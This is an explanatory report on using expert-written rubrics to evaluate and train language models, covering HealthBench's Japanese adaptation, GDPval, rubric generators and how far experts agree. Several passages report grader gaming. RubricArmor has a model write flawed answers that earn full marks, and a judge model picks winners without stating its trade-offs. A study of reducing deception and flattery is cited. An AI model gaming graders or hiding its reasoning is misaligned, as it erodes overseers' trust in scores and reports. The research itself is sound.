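The best evidence on differences between countries comes from the two Japanese studies. In the 2025 study, a language model labeled HealthBench's content by whether it suited Japan, and no physician checked the labels. The model judged that 17% of the conversations needed changes or didn't apply there, compared with 61% of the "rubric criteria". But the counts behind the 61% add up to 5,000, which is the number of conversations, while HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria. The model therefore seems to have given each rubric a single label, and one unsuitable criterion may have been enough to mark a whole rubric for change.

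The 2026 study did involve physicians, and it classified 335 of 1,021 criteria, about a third, as adapted to Japanese healthcare. Even that share may be too high for HealthBench as a whole, because the researchers mostly sampled conversations they expected to need changes.

In one case about acute chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user, correctly for Japan, to call 119 for an ambulance. The answer scored 51% under a direct translation of the rubric, partly because the rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised the answer for not suggesting aspirin. The same answer scored 84% under the adapted rubric. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met the translated criterion on emergency calls, while 48 met the adapted one.

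The original physician's choice of Brazilian numbers was sensible because the conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese. The criterion failed because someone applied it to a different user. A physician could avoid this by asking for the emergency number where the user lives, much as the lawyer did in the tenant rubric by asking for the state or country.

A more serious difference is that American and Japanese guidelines divide high blood pressure into different stages, so an answer that is correct under one can lose points under a criterion based on the other. The 2025 study also describes a rubric that allowed up to ten nights of unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, on the scalp. The researchers considered this dangerous in Japan, where the drug is available only by prescription. Linking criteria to guidelines would help in such cases only if the developer knew which country's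 guidelines to use.

Some apparent conflicts are less clear. A model advised a person with diabetes to eat tofu and natto (fermented soybeans), and failed a criterion that listed tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, which suit a Western diet better than a Japanese one. But the judge also noted that the answer hadn't recommended more protein to keep the person full, a requirement that applied wherever the person lived.

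Adapting the rubrics to fix these mismatches changed the order of the 18 models only slightly and raised their average score by 2.7 points. But when Hisada and colleagues scored the same answers with both the translated and adapted rubrics, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when they marked the same criterion again. Errors in both directions partly cancel in an average, but training compares answers to one request at a time. If one of a model's sampled answers to the Japanese user gave a Brazilian number, training on the translated rubric would reward it.

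### Where no guideline applies

Many criteria cover matters that guidelines rarely settle, such as how much detail a worried parent needs or when to ask a question before answering. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the consensus criteria, and 70% were labelled normative by majority vote, meaning they depended on a value judgment more than a fact or a procedure. The models agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain. In the Japanese version, about 29% of the criteria concern accuracy, and most of the rest concern completeness, awareness of the user's situation and communication.

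Guidelines also can't supply most of the weights. GRADE can rate the evidence behind a recommendation as strong, but it can't determine whether a reply to a particular user should lose 3 points or 8 for omitting that recommendation.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, about the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Disagreement rose to 28.0% where the user had left out information or asked an ambiguous question. Physicians seem to share a view of how to answer when the science is unsettled, rather than relying only on personal opinion, and to differ more over what to assume about the person asking. The finding covers only the consensus criteria, and criteria from a single physician could well be more personal.

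Neither guidelines nor physicians can account for every mistake, and adding criteria to a rubric helps only if they cover the mistake an answer makes. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether rubrics could distinguish original answers from versions containing hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes invent. On HealthBench, rubrics with more criteria did better at first, but the benefit levelled off.

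### Successors and current scores

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test of the work clinicians do. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe it as 525 tasks selected from 15,079 real conversations with clinicians, so it relies less on invented conversations than the original HealthBench did. Physicians' answers scored 43.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, and ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0%. The physicians again had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

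GPT-5.4's narrow lead over physicians calls for some caution. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for the vendor TietAI, found that the standard test program gave the system being tested only the user's last message, although 22% of the tasks included earlier messages. Giving their own system the whole conversation raised its score by 5 to 6 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and the physicians. Their finished system scored 62.7%. Models have improved since, and OpenAI says every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on the test, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

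The Japanese version gives more recent scores, from October and November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 62.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 61.3% and GPT-6.1-Sol with 57.4%. These can't be compared with scores on the English original, because the conversations, criteria and judge are different. Across all 18 models, the weakest area was awareness of the user's context, at 38%.

HealthBench sums an answer's points, so minor points can make up for a serious omission. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese successor, instead uses a threshold, and an answer passes only if it covers enough of the criteria together.

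The work on the Japanese version also shows how physicians and models can share the writing of rubrics. GPT-5.5 proposed changes and cited Japanese sources, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The model was good at replacing the names of drugs, institutions and guidelines, but it tended to add detail. Physicians did most of the removing, splitting and reweighting, which require deciding what matters. They also caught five criteria that only looked Japanese, including one that named a Japanese institution for a service that doesn't exist in Japan.

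### What OpenAI says about training

OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and that physicians influence the model as well as test it. In January 2026, it wrote that physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training" (OpenAI, 2026). *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that this feedback affected how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician and how it avoids oversimplifying.

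By June, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, or about 2,700 for each member of the network. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and other criteria, which it says help researchers measure the quality of answers. It has not said whether it also uses these rubrics as rewards. The feedback could enter training as rewards, comparisons or corrected answers, or through researchers who read it and then change the training data.

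If the same network of physicians supplies both the training feedback and the test rubrics, a rising HealthBench score partly measures how well OpenAI's model has learned those physicians' standards. The score is still useful if the standards are good, but physicians outside the network would provide a more independent test.

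## What experts add to what models can write themselves

In OpenAI's June 2026 test, a panel of physicians preferred answers from ChatGPT's free model to answers written by other physicians. If lawyers would likewise prefer a model's answer to the tenant over a lawyer's, a developer may gain little by paying a lawyer to write one, and a model might write the rubric too. The evidence on rubrics differs from the evidence on answers.

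### What imitation can teach

Training on a demonstration works much like pre-training. At each position in the lawyer's answer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the penalty depends on the probability it gave to the token she wrote:

penalty = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the tenant's question and y_t is the token at position t in the lawyer's answer. A token to which the model assigned a 90% probability adds 0.11 to the penalty, and one to which it assigned 10% adds 2.30. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total.

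Demonstrations can teach a model the form of a good answer, such as asking where a tenant lives before naming a deadline. They can teach it what order to work in, such as establishing which landlord held the deposit before considering the deductions. They can also supply facts missing from public text, perhaps which papers the clerk of a particular court always asks for.

But the formula doesn't measure whether the answer is good. If the lawyer forgets to suggest photographing the flat, the model lowers its penalty by leaving that out too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a pre-trained model, which predicts likely text, tends to match the quality of the text it is given, so mediocre writing leads to more mediocre writing.

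A model can still do better than the average expert it learns from. Suppose ten lawyers answer the same question, seven give the right deadline, and the other three each give a different wrong one. A model that imitates all ten will give the right deadline a probability of about 70%. If it then always picks the most likely answer, it will be right every time on this question. This works only when the correct answer is the most common one, and it won't produce an argument that none of the ten thought of.

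Training with a reward doesn't have this limit. If the model writes 16 answers and one is better than anything the lawyer would have written, her rubric can still give it the highest score. She only has to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than writing one.

### GDPval's comparison of models and professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), from OpenAI, is the largest public comparison of models' work with professionals' work. OpenAI chose the five highest-paid mainly digital occupations, by total pay, in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP. People with at least four years' experience in those occupations, and 14 on average, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or presentation that the professional produced. The tasks took seven hours on average,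 and the longest took several weeks.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's without knowing which was which. A comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons and preferring the professional's in the rest. The result is more credible because OpenAI designed the test and reported that a competitor's model came first.

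Later GDPval scores are much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, so graders preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's only about 15% of the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, notes that the win rate is a separate measure, so the 84.9% could include many ties. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, which makes the trend harder to follow after GPT-5.5.

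Some of the models' success may come from presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat layout swayed graders, since both models did much better on spreadsheets and other formatted files than on plain text. Poor formatting could also hurt a model's results. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files for visible faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points, although the instructions contained no professional knowledge.

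Other tests have found larger gaps. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses complex projects built by industry experts, and in July the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 56% on the rubrics. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best-looking files but earned only 42%. Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026) uses deliberately hard tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. These percentages aren't comparable with GDPval's, because they measure how much of a standard the model met, and a human professional might not meet all of it either.

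In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by contrast, advertises professional outputs "that match industry standards". Both could be right. GDPval puts everything the model needs into the request, whereas Epoch AI's employees know a good deal that nobody writes into a request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse with less context.

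### Demonstrations after GDPval

If graders prefer the professional's version only 15% of the time, training on all the professionals' versions could easily make the model worse. There is some sign of this with HealthBench, where imitating physicians' answers produced the lowest score in one of the experiments on rubric training. The paper on Rubricon, a system for generating rubrics, reports that these answers didn't score highly even on the physicians' own rubrics. Rubricon used them only as examples, not as ideal answers.

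A developer could instead ask professionals to review the model's work first and write their own only when necessary. Suppose a lawyer needs seven hours to produce a piece of work and one hour to review a model's version. Writing 100 demonstrations would take her 700 hours. Reviewing 100 model versions and writing her own only for the 15 that fell short would take 205 hours, and her demonstrations would cover the tasks from which the model has most to learn.

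This assumes the lawyer can tell which 15 they are. GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, even though they had two versions to compare. A lawyer who sees only the model's version might well approve something she would reject if she could compare it with a better one.

Demonstrations probably remain more valuable for work that GDPval leaves out. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on proprietary software, conversations with other people or extensive tacit knowledge (skills people use but can't spell out). A model can't learn a law firm's internal filing system from the public internet. This may be why vendors pay for simulated workplaces, where the record of how someone did the job is as valuable as the finished document.

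### Rubrics from a small model

Rubrics written by a model can leave out much of what experts would include. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to write rubrics for HealthBench conversations and compared them with the physicians'. Even with a low threshold for similarity, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no counterpart in the model's rubrics, and about the same share of the model's criteria had none in the physicians'. Dhole and Agichtein call the model's unmatched criteria hallucinations, but a criterion that no physician wrote may still be a good one.

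In one conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The model's rubric has criteria for a quick transfer, a list of danger signs and clear steps for arranging transport. These are sensible, but most would suit almost any emergency. The physicians' rubric also rewards telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby. It takes into account that she may be alone, deducting 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself.

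The model's rubric has another fault, which Dhole and Agichtein don't discuss. All five of its negative criteria penalize something good. For example, an answer would lose 4 points if it "Does not downplay the urgency". An answer that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points and lose 17, for a total of zero. Errors of this kind may explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. Spotting a reversed sign doesn't require medical training, so part of the gap reflects a weak model rather than missing expertise.

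The model's rubrics came closer to the physicians' when Dhole and Agichtein showed it the physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar questions. The share of criteria it missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the correlation between scores under its rubrics and scores under the physicians' rose from 0.43 to 0.55. These examples are still expert input, but a physician's rubric for one question helps the model write rubrics for many others.

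Training the model to imitate physicians' rubrics made its own rubrics closer to theirs in wording but not in meaning. A measure of shared wording rose from 0.23 to 0.31, while a measure of shared meaning fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

However, matching the physicians' rubrics is an imperfect goal, because they can contain conflicting criteria. The rubric for the woman in labour gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but takes away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A generated rubric that avoided this conflict would count as less similar to the physicians' rubric.

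### Repairing rubrics without experts

Stronger models and better procedures close some of the gap. Rubricon is the work of Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, at Handshake AI, which sells experts' work to AI developers. Their system has GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for a request and tests every criterion on answers from a strong model and a weak one:

edge = share of strong answers that pass − share of weak answers that pass

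Suppose four of five strong answers about the deposit distinguish damage from ordinary wear, but only one of three weak answers does. The edge is the difference between those shares, 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, so the criterion seems to reward quality. The system keeps the draft with the highest average edge, looks for gaps in it, adds criteria to fill them, and deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10. It then repeats the adding and deleting.

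Relying on the edge can make the system delete a criterion that a lawyer would keep. If the strong model confidently states a wrong deadline and the weak model never mentions one, the criterion "states no incorrect deadline" gets a negative edge, because the weak answers pass and the strong ones fail, so the system would delete it. The test tends to treat criteria that catch mistakes typical of the best models as faulty, even though those are the mistakes a developer most wants to correct.

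Tkachenko and colleagues evaluated the generated rubrics by ranking answers from eight models, some newer than GPT-5.1, once with the generated rubric and once with the experts'. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.428 across four sets of tasks, 9% higher than the best rival generator's 0.393. Very roughly, a correlation of 0.43 means that two rubrics agree about which of two answers is better 65% of the time, compared with 63% for the rival.

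Even the better figure leaves a good deal of disagreement, though some of it may not be due to the generator. Tkachenko and colleagues compared each generated rubric with one expert rubric, and a second expert's rubric might also have ranked the answers differently. The generator also had some expert help: for the legal and financial tasks in one of the four sets, it had access to an expert's step-by-step reasoning, and its correlation there was the highest, at 0.516.

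They then trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters on 1,204 HealthBench conversations, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with the rival's. On 500 other conversations, scored with physicians' rubrics, Rubricon's version did 4.5% better, or about three points out of 100. They didn't train a third version on physicians' rubrics, so the experiment doesn't measure what physicians would have added. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, rubrics written by a model that could see a reference answer did about as well as human-written ones.

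Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *RubricArmor* uses a more adversarial method, in which one model tries to write a bad answer that earns full marks. If a rubric only checks that the answer names the capital of France, the model might write that Paris is the capital and lies in Asia. If a second model confirms that the fault is serious, a third rewrites the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

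On nine sets of paired answers, the finished rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Training with the finished rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described what might go wrong instead of writing out the bad answer. The rubrics hardly got longer, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

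The choice of model often mattered more than the procedure. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's unaided rubrics were right 62% of the time and its repaired ones 74%. GLM-5.1, a stronger model, reached 85% unaided, and repairs added only about one point. On a set of difficult chat questions, the unaided rubrics of all five models scored between 72% and 76%. Better models seem to write much better rubrics when a problem has a right answer, but only slightly better ones when people have to judge which reply is better.

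For problems with right answers, an expert may only need to supply a relatively small number of correct solutions, without writing any criteria. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, gave a model failed attempts at problems in fields such as chemical engineering, together with the correct solutions. The model identified the errors in each attempt and compiled a checklist of about 250 errors. Training with such checklists worked nearly as well as training with automatic checks and used less than 20% as many known answers.

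### Rubrics that preferred the model's prose

Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that two models preferred model-written sections of research papers to the originals, a failure that a model would have trouble detecting by itself. They removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from good papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals. When asked simply which was better, they chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they scored both versions with rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped generate, the replacement scored higher every time.

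The rubrics listed claims, methods and results that the section should cover. A model's introduction tended to cram in something from every part of the paper and scored well, while the human author lost points for deliberately leaving most of that for later. HealthBench may similarly underrate physicians' short answers.

Li and colleagues used another model, rather than hired writers, to improve the rubrics. It repeatedly revised the instructions for generating them to try to make human-written sections outscore model-written ones. On papers they had not used in this process, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human-written sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model-written ones. The revised rubrics rewarded choosing what belongs in a section and keeping to it.

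The new ranking isn't independent evidence that the humans wrote better, because the procedure counted any preference for the human version as a success. It could have found a difference between human and model text that has little to do with quality. The training results are somewhat reassuring. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with the revised rubrics and compared its sections with the untrained model's without knowing which was which. They used their own papers, which they knew well, and preferred the trained version 16 times out of 18. A version trained in the same way to continue stories from out-of-copyright books won 19 times out of 20. However, the researchers were judging their own method, and these comparisons didn't include the human originals.

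Here the experts contributed writing they had published years earlier for other readers. Using it is much cheaper than commissioning rubrics, but it requires a large stock of finished work that someone has already recognised as good. Such a stock exists for papers, novels and Wikipedia articles, but mostly not for lawyers' private advice to tenants.

### Judging research nobody has done yet

A research proposal is harder to judge than a finished paper because nobody knows yet whether the idea will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. A model wrote the proposals, and groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Sometimes they disagreed because one of them had misread a proposal. Discussing the proposals and keeping only strongly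 held preferences raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that researchers from outside the discussion would choose the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, plus or minus about 10 points, and most models' results were hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right.

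The test is small, and it somewhat favours people because Baig and colleagues selected cases on which people tend to agree. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 performed near chance on it, while doing very well on tests of practical work. Being good at carrying out tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at judging which tasks are worth doing.

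*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests the same with a much larger set of proposals. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and experts compared some of them blind with papers that researchers later published in 2026. The models' proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a rubric that mostly rewards presentation would miss the largest gap.

Models need less of this judgment when the result is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents could check each idea against public tests, and their best methods significantly reduced the faults.

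### From writing to checking

Experts' direction still makes a clear difference before anyone writes an answer or a rubric. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, an AI agent designed tests for other AI agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on a test the agent designed alone, so the test was far too easy. Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a person gave the agent one sentence about what to measure, which was whether authors' replies to reviewers resolve the criticism. It scored 65.9 when the person gave the agent a detailed plan and a selection of source material. Each test had only ten tasks, and the person's sources may have helped as much as the instructions. But the gap is large, and it fits developers' willingness to pay for stumpers, since a model has trouble finding questions that expose its own weaknesses.

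Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that a model draft each rubric and an expert always review it. Their employer could sell experts' time for the review, but presumably fewer hours per rubric than if experts wrote the drafts, so the recommendation only partly serves its commercial interest. The specialists behind the Japanese version of HealthBench already worked largely this way, and OpenAI's physicians also review models' answers.

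In some projects, experts are therefore moving from writing to checking what models write, but they still do both. Mercor's contractors were still writing ideal answers and rubrics by hand when Dzieza interviewed them, and its simulated companies depend on people who spend days writing documents. No developer has published how it splits its spending between writing and checking.

Checking also has a weakness that the time savings can hide. A reviewer can easily correct what is on the page, but she has to think of what is missing herself, and she has little reason to try when the draft looks plausible. A tired physician reading the ten criteria for the woman in labour might fix the reversed signs and approve the rest without thinking of the umbilical cord.

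## How far experts agree, and how much they can put into words

When one lawyer reviews a rubric, the developer learns only that lawyer's view of what it should contain. Another lawyer might have deleted a criterion the first approved, or marked the same answer differently. Researchers measure several kinds of agreement between experts, who can agree closely in one way and disagree considerably in another.

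### Correcting for chance

Suppose two lawyers check 200 answers about the deposit against one criterion, whether the answer distinguishes damage from ordinary wear. Each marks 160 answers (80%) as meeting it, and they give the same verdict on 150 (75%). That sounds respectable. But two people who marked 80% of answers as "met" at random would both choose "met" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose "not met" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. *Cohen's kappa*, the usual form of kappa for two raters, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

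kappa = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

This is so low because the lawyers mostly fail different answers. They both pass 135 answers, both fail 15 and split on 50. Each lawyer fails 40 answers, and the other passes 25 of those, so a developer who wanted a list of bad answers would get a rather different one from each lawyer.

Kappa also depends on how often the raters say yes, so kappas from different datasets are only roughly comparable. If each lawyer had passed half the answers and they had still agreed on 75%, the agreement expected by chance would be 50% and kappa would be 0.50. For marks on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance.

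### Published figures

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scale AI dataset for which 182 professionals wrote 1,100 law and finance tasks and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. On 101 of the tasks, two experts marked whether answers from two models met each criterion. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.589. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for NVIDIA's dataset of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Two more annotators with the same expertise made 1,127 of the original judgments again, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.912.

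Narrow criteria probably explain part of ProfBench's high figure. One requires an answer to state that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, which a reader can check almost word for word. But Scale AI also told its experts to write objective criteria. ProfBench doesn't seem easier for judge models, either. The best ones scored a macro-F1 of about 0.79 against human verdicts there and 0.80 on PRBench, although ProfBench's judges couldn't see the original request. Some of the gap between the two kappas therefore remains unexplained. It is also risky to assume 0.912 for other professional rubrics, since physicians reached only about 0.36 on HealthBench's consensus criteria.

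Experts agree much less when they rate broad qualities. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model answers to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness.

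| Source | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether a criterion is justified | 93.9%, not corrected for chance |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion | kappa 0.589 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion | kappa 0.912 |
| Jafari and colleagues | How good an answer is on eight broad qualities | ICC 0.087 to 0.295 |

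Researchers commonly call agreement between raters poor when the intraclass correlation is below 0.40. The psychiatrists agreed least about whether the model was clear about its own limits. One of them gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this quality, and reserved high marks for answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer wasn't presented as therapy and included a suggestion to seek professional help. This second psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

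An ICC also falls when the answers are similar in quality, which may partly explain the low figures. And three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such splits are in the profession. But in interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist explained a consistent way of judging, so the disagreement over limits wasn't due to carelessness.

### Agreeing on a criterion but not on its place in the rubric

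The 93.9% in the table comes from experts who had not written the tasks and who checked whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. A typical PRBench rubric has 17 or 18 criteria, so they rejected about one per rubric. A second expert had already reviewed and edited the criteria, which would raise the figure. ProfBench's criteria were also revised, and its reviewers marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement at some stage. Experts therefore disagreed about criteria fairly often before the revisions, and the published kappa doesn't reflect that.

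Neither figure measures whether a second expert would have chosen the same criteria and weights. In PRBench, the expert writing a rubric gave each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. This probably makes each expert's weights more consistent, but another lawyer might choose a different level. Two lawyers could agree that it is reasonable for an answer to mention an itemised list of deductions, and agree on which answers do, while one would give the criterion 7 points and the other would leave it out.

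The psychiatrists' dispute shows how easily a narrow criterion can hide disagreement among experts. If the rubric had asked whether the answer explicitly says that it comes from an AI and not a professional, all three would probably have given nearly identical marks, and kappa would have been high. They would still have disagreed about whether an answer needs to say so, but the person who wrote the criterion would have decided that for them.

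### How much the weights matter

In the chest-tightness example, halving the penalty for a diagnosis changed which of two answers scored higher. Two experts could therefore agree on every criterion, and on whether each answer meets it, but still prefer different answers because they weight the criteria differently.

Weights don't always affect the result, however. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, analysed 30,425 comparisons in which people judged pairs of answers on four broad criteria. In 78% of them, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so any positive weights would have given the same winner. The rest were either ties on every criterion or conflicts, in which each answer was better on at least one criterion and the winner depends on the weights. Conflicts are presumably more common under a rubric with 17 criteria, because each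 answer has more chances to do something the other doesn't.

If the rubric doesn't settle a conflict between merits, the judge model may settle it without stating how. Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of answers with conflicting merits, in both orders, and gave it no rule for trading one merit against another. The model could decline to choose, but it picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it had made.

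For *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026), Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues asked 84 supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each chapter of a student thesis. The supervisors' average weights differed from those built into an AI grading system by up to 16 percentage points. Yet giving the system the supervisors' weights reduced its average gap from human marks only from 11.18% to 10.85%, a change that could be due to chance. When two supervisors marked the same thesis, the gap between their marks was 4.44%.

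A student who does well on one criterion probably does well on most others, which would explain why reweighting changed so little. The supervisors who gave the weights also had not marked the theses. Weights could matter more in training, which often compares answers of similar quality, although removing the importance labels did no harm in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

The choice of criteria also affects scores. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three rubrics for each programming task. On average, the three sets had almost the same number of criteria, between 10.4 and 10.5, and divided the weight among broad headings in almost the same way. But the score of a given piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as when a judge reused the same rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020). The same model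 wrote all three from the same instructions, so rubrics by experts with different training may well differ more.

Asking which of two criteria matters more, instead of asking for a number, may make weights less arbitrary. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a language model compare every pair of criteria in a rubric, then calculate the weights that best fit its choices. The comparisons also reveal contradictions, such as ranking the deadline above the itemised list, the list above plain wording, and plain wording above the deadline. The calculated weights produced more accurate scores than equal weights did. Experts could make the same comparisons, though a rubric with 17 criteria would require 136 of them.

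### Nine experts and their stated criteria

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts' descriptions of their own standards help a model match their judgments. Three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. They scored each proposal separately on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. In a later questionnaire, they described their backgrounds, explained how they scored each quality, and gave reasons for their scores on a few examples.

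The researchers then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, predict each expert's scores. They used *model editing*, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters, mostly to change individual facts. The edits used a few proposals that the expert had scored and part of the questionnaire. From the questionnaire, one version used only the expert's background, another added the stated criteria, and a third also added the reasons. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

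With the background alone, accuracy averaged 29.4% across the nine experts, compared with 16.1% for the unedited model. Adding the criteria lowered the average to 26.3%. Accuracy fell for seven experts, stayed the same for one and rose by two points for another. The largest fall was from 31.7% to 18.3%. Adding the experts' reasons as well lowered the average to 24.3%. Ordinary training on each expert's scored proposals, without any of these descriptions, reached 33.3%.

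Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, but there are other possible explanations. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising decisions they had made in some other way. The editing method may also work poorly with longer descriptions. A judge model normally reads a rubric as part of its instructions, and the study didn't test whether the experts' criteria would have helped a model that read them that way.

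The numbers are also small. For the expert with the largest fall, the percentages are consistent with a drop from 19 to 11 correct predictions out of 60. If the criteria had no effect and each change was equally likely to be up or down, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. The study used one task, one small model and one editing method. It gives good reason to doubt that stated criteria always help, but it doesn't show that they usually hurt.

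Accuracy also varied with the quality being judged, averaging 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness across the experts and successive rounds of editing. Lin and colleagues explain this by how much a judge can learn from the proposal itself and how much depends on outside knowledge or values. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because it seems to require outside knowledge but its accuracy was 34%.

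The experts didn't fully agree with themselves either. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many repeat scores they collected, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. If the result holds in a larger sample, even a perfect description of an expert's standard wouldn't always predict her next score.

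### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger pick it out of a crowd. Chen and colleagues define a rubric as a way to turn implicit judgments of quality into explicit, independent criteria. If professional judgment is partly tacit, this conversion will lose something even when the expert is careful and has enough time.

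If Polanyi is right that we know more than we can tell, a rubric should work well for things an expert can name, such as deadlines and warning signs, and less well for judging whether a letter to a landlord strikes the right tone. An expert should sometimes prefer an answer that her own rubric scores lower. Adding criteria should help less and less, because the knowledge still missing from the rubric is what she can't state.

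Comparisons should capture more of the knowledge that experts struggle to put into words. A lawyer can choose the better of two letters without defining what makes it better, but her choices also reflect her tastes and mistakes.

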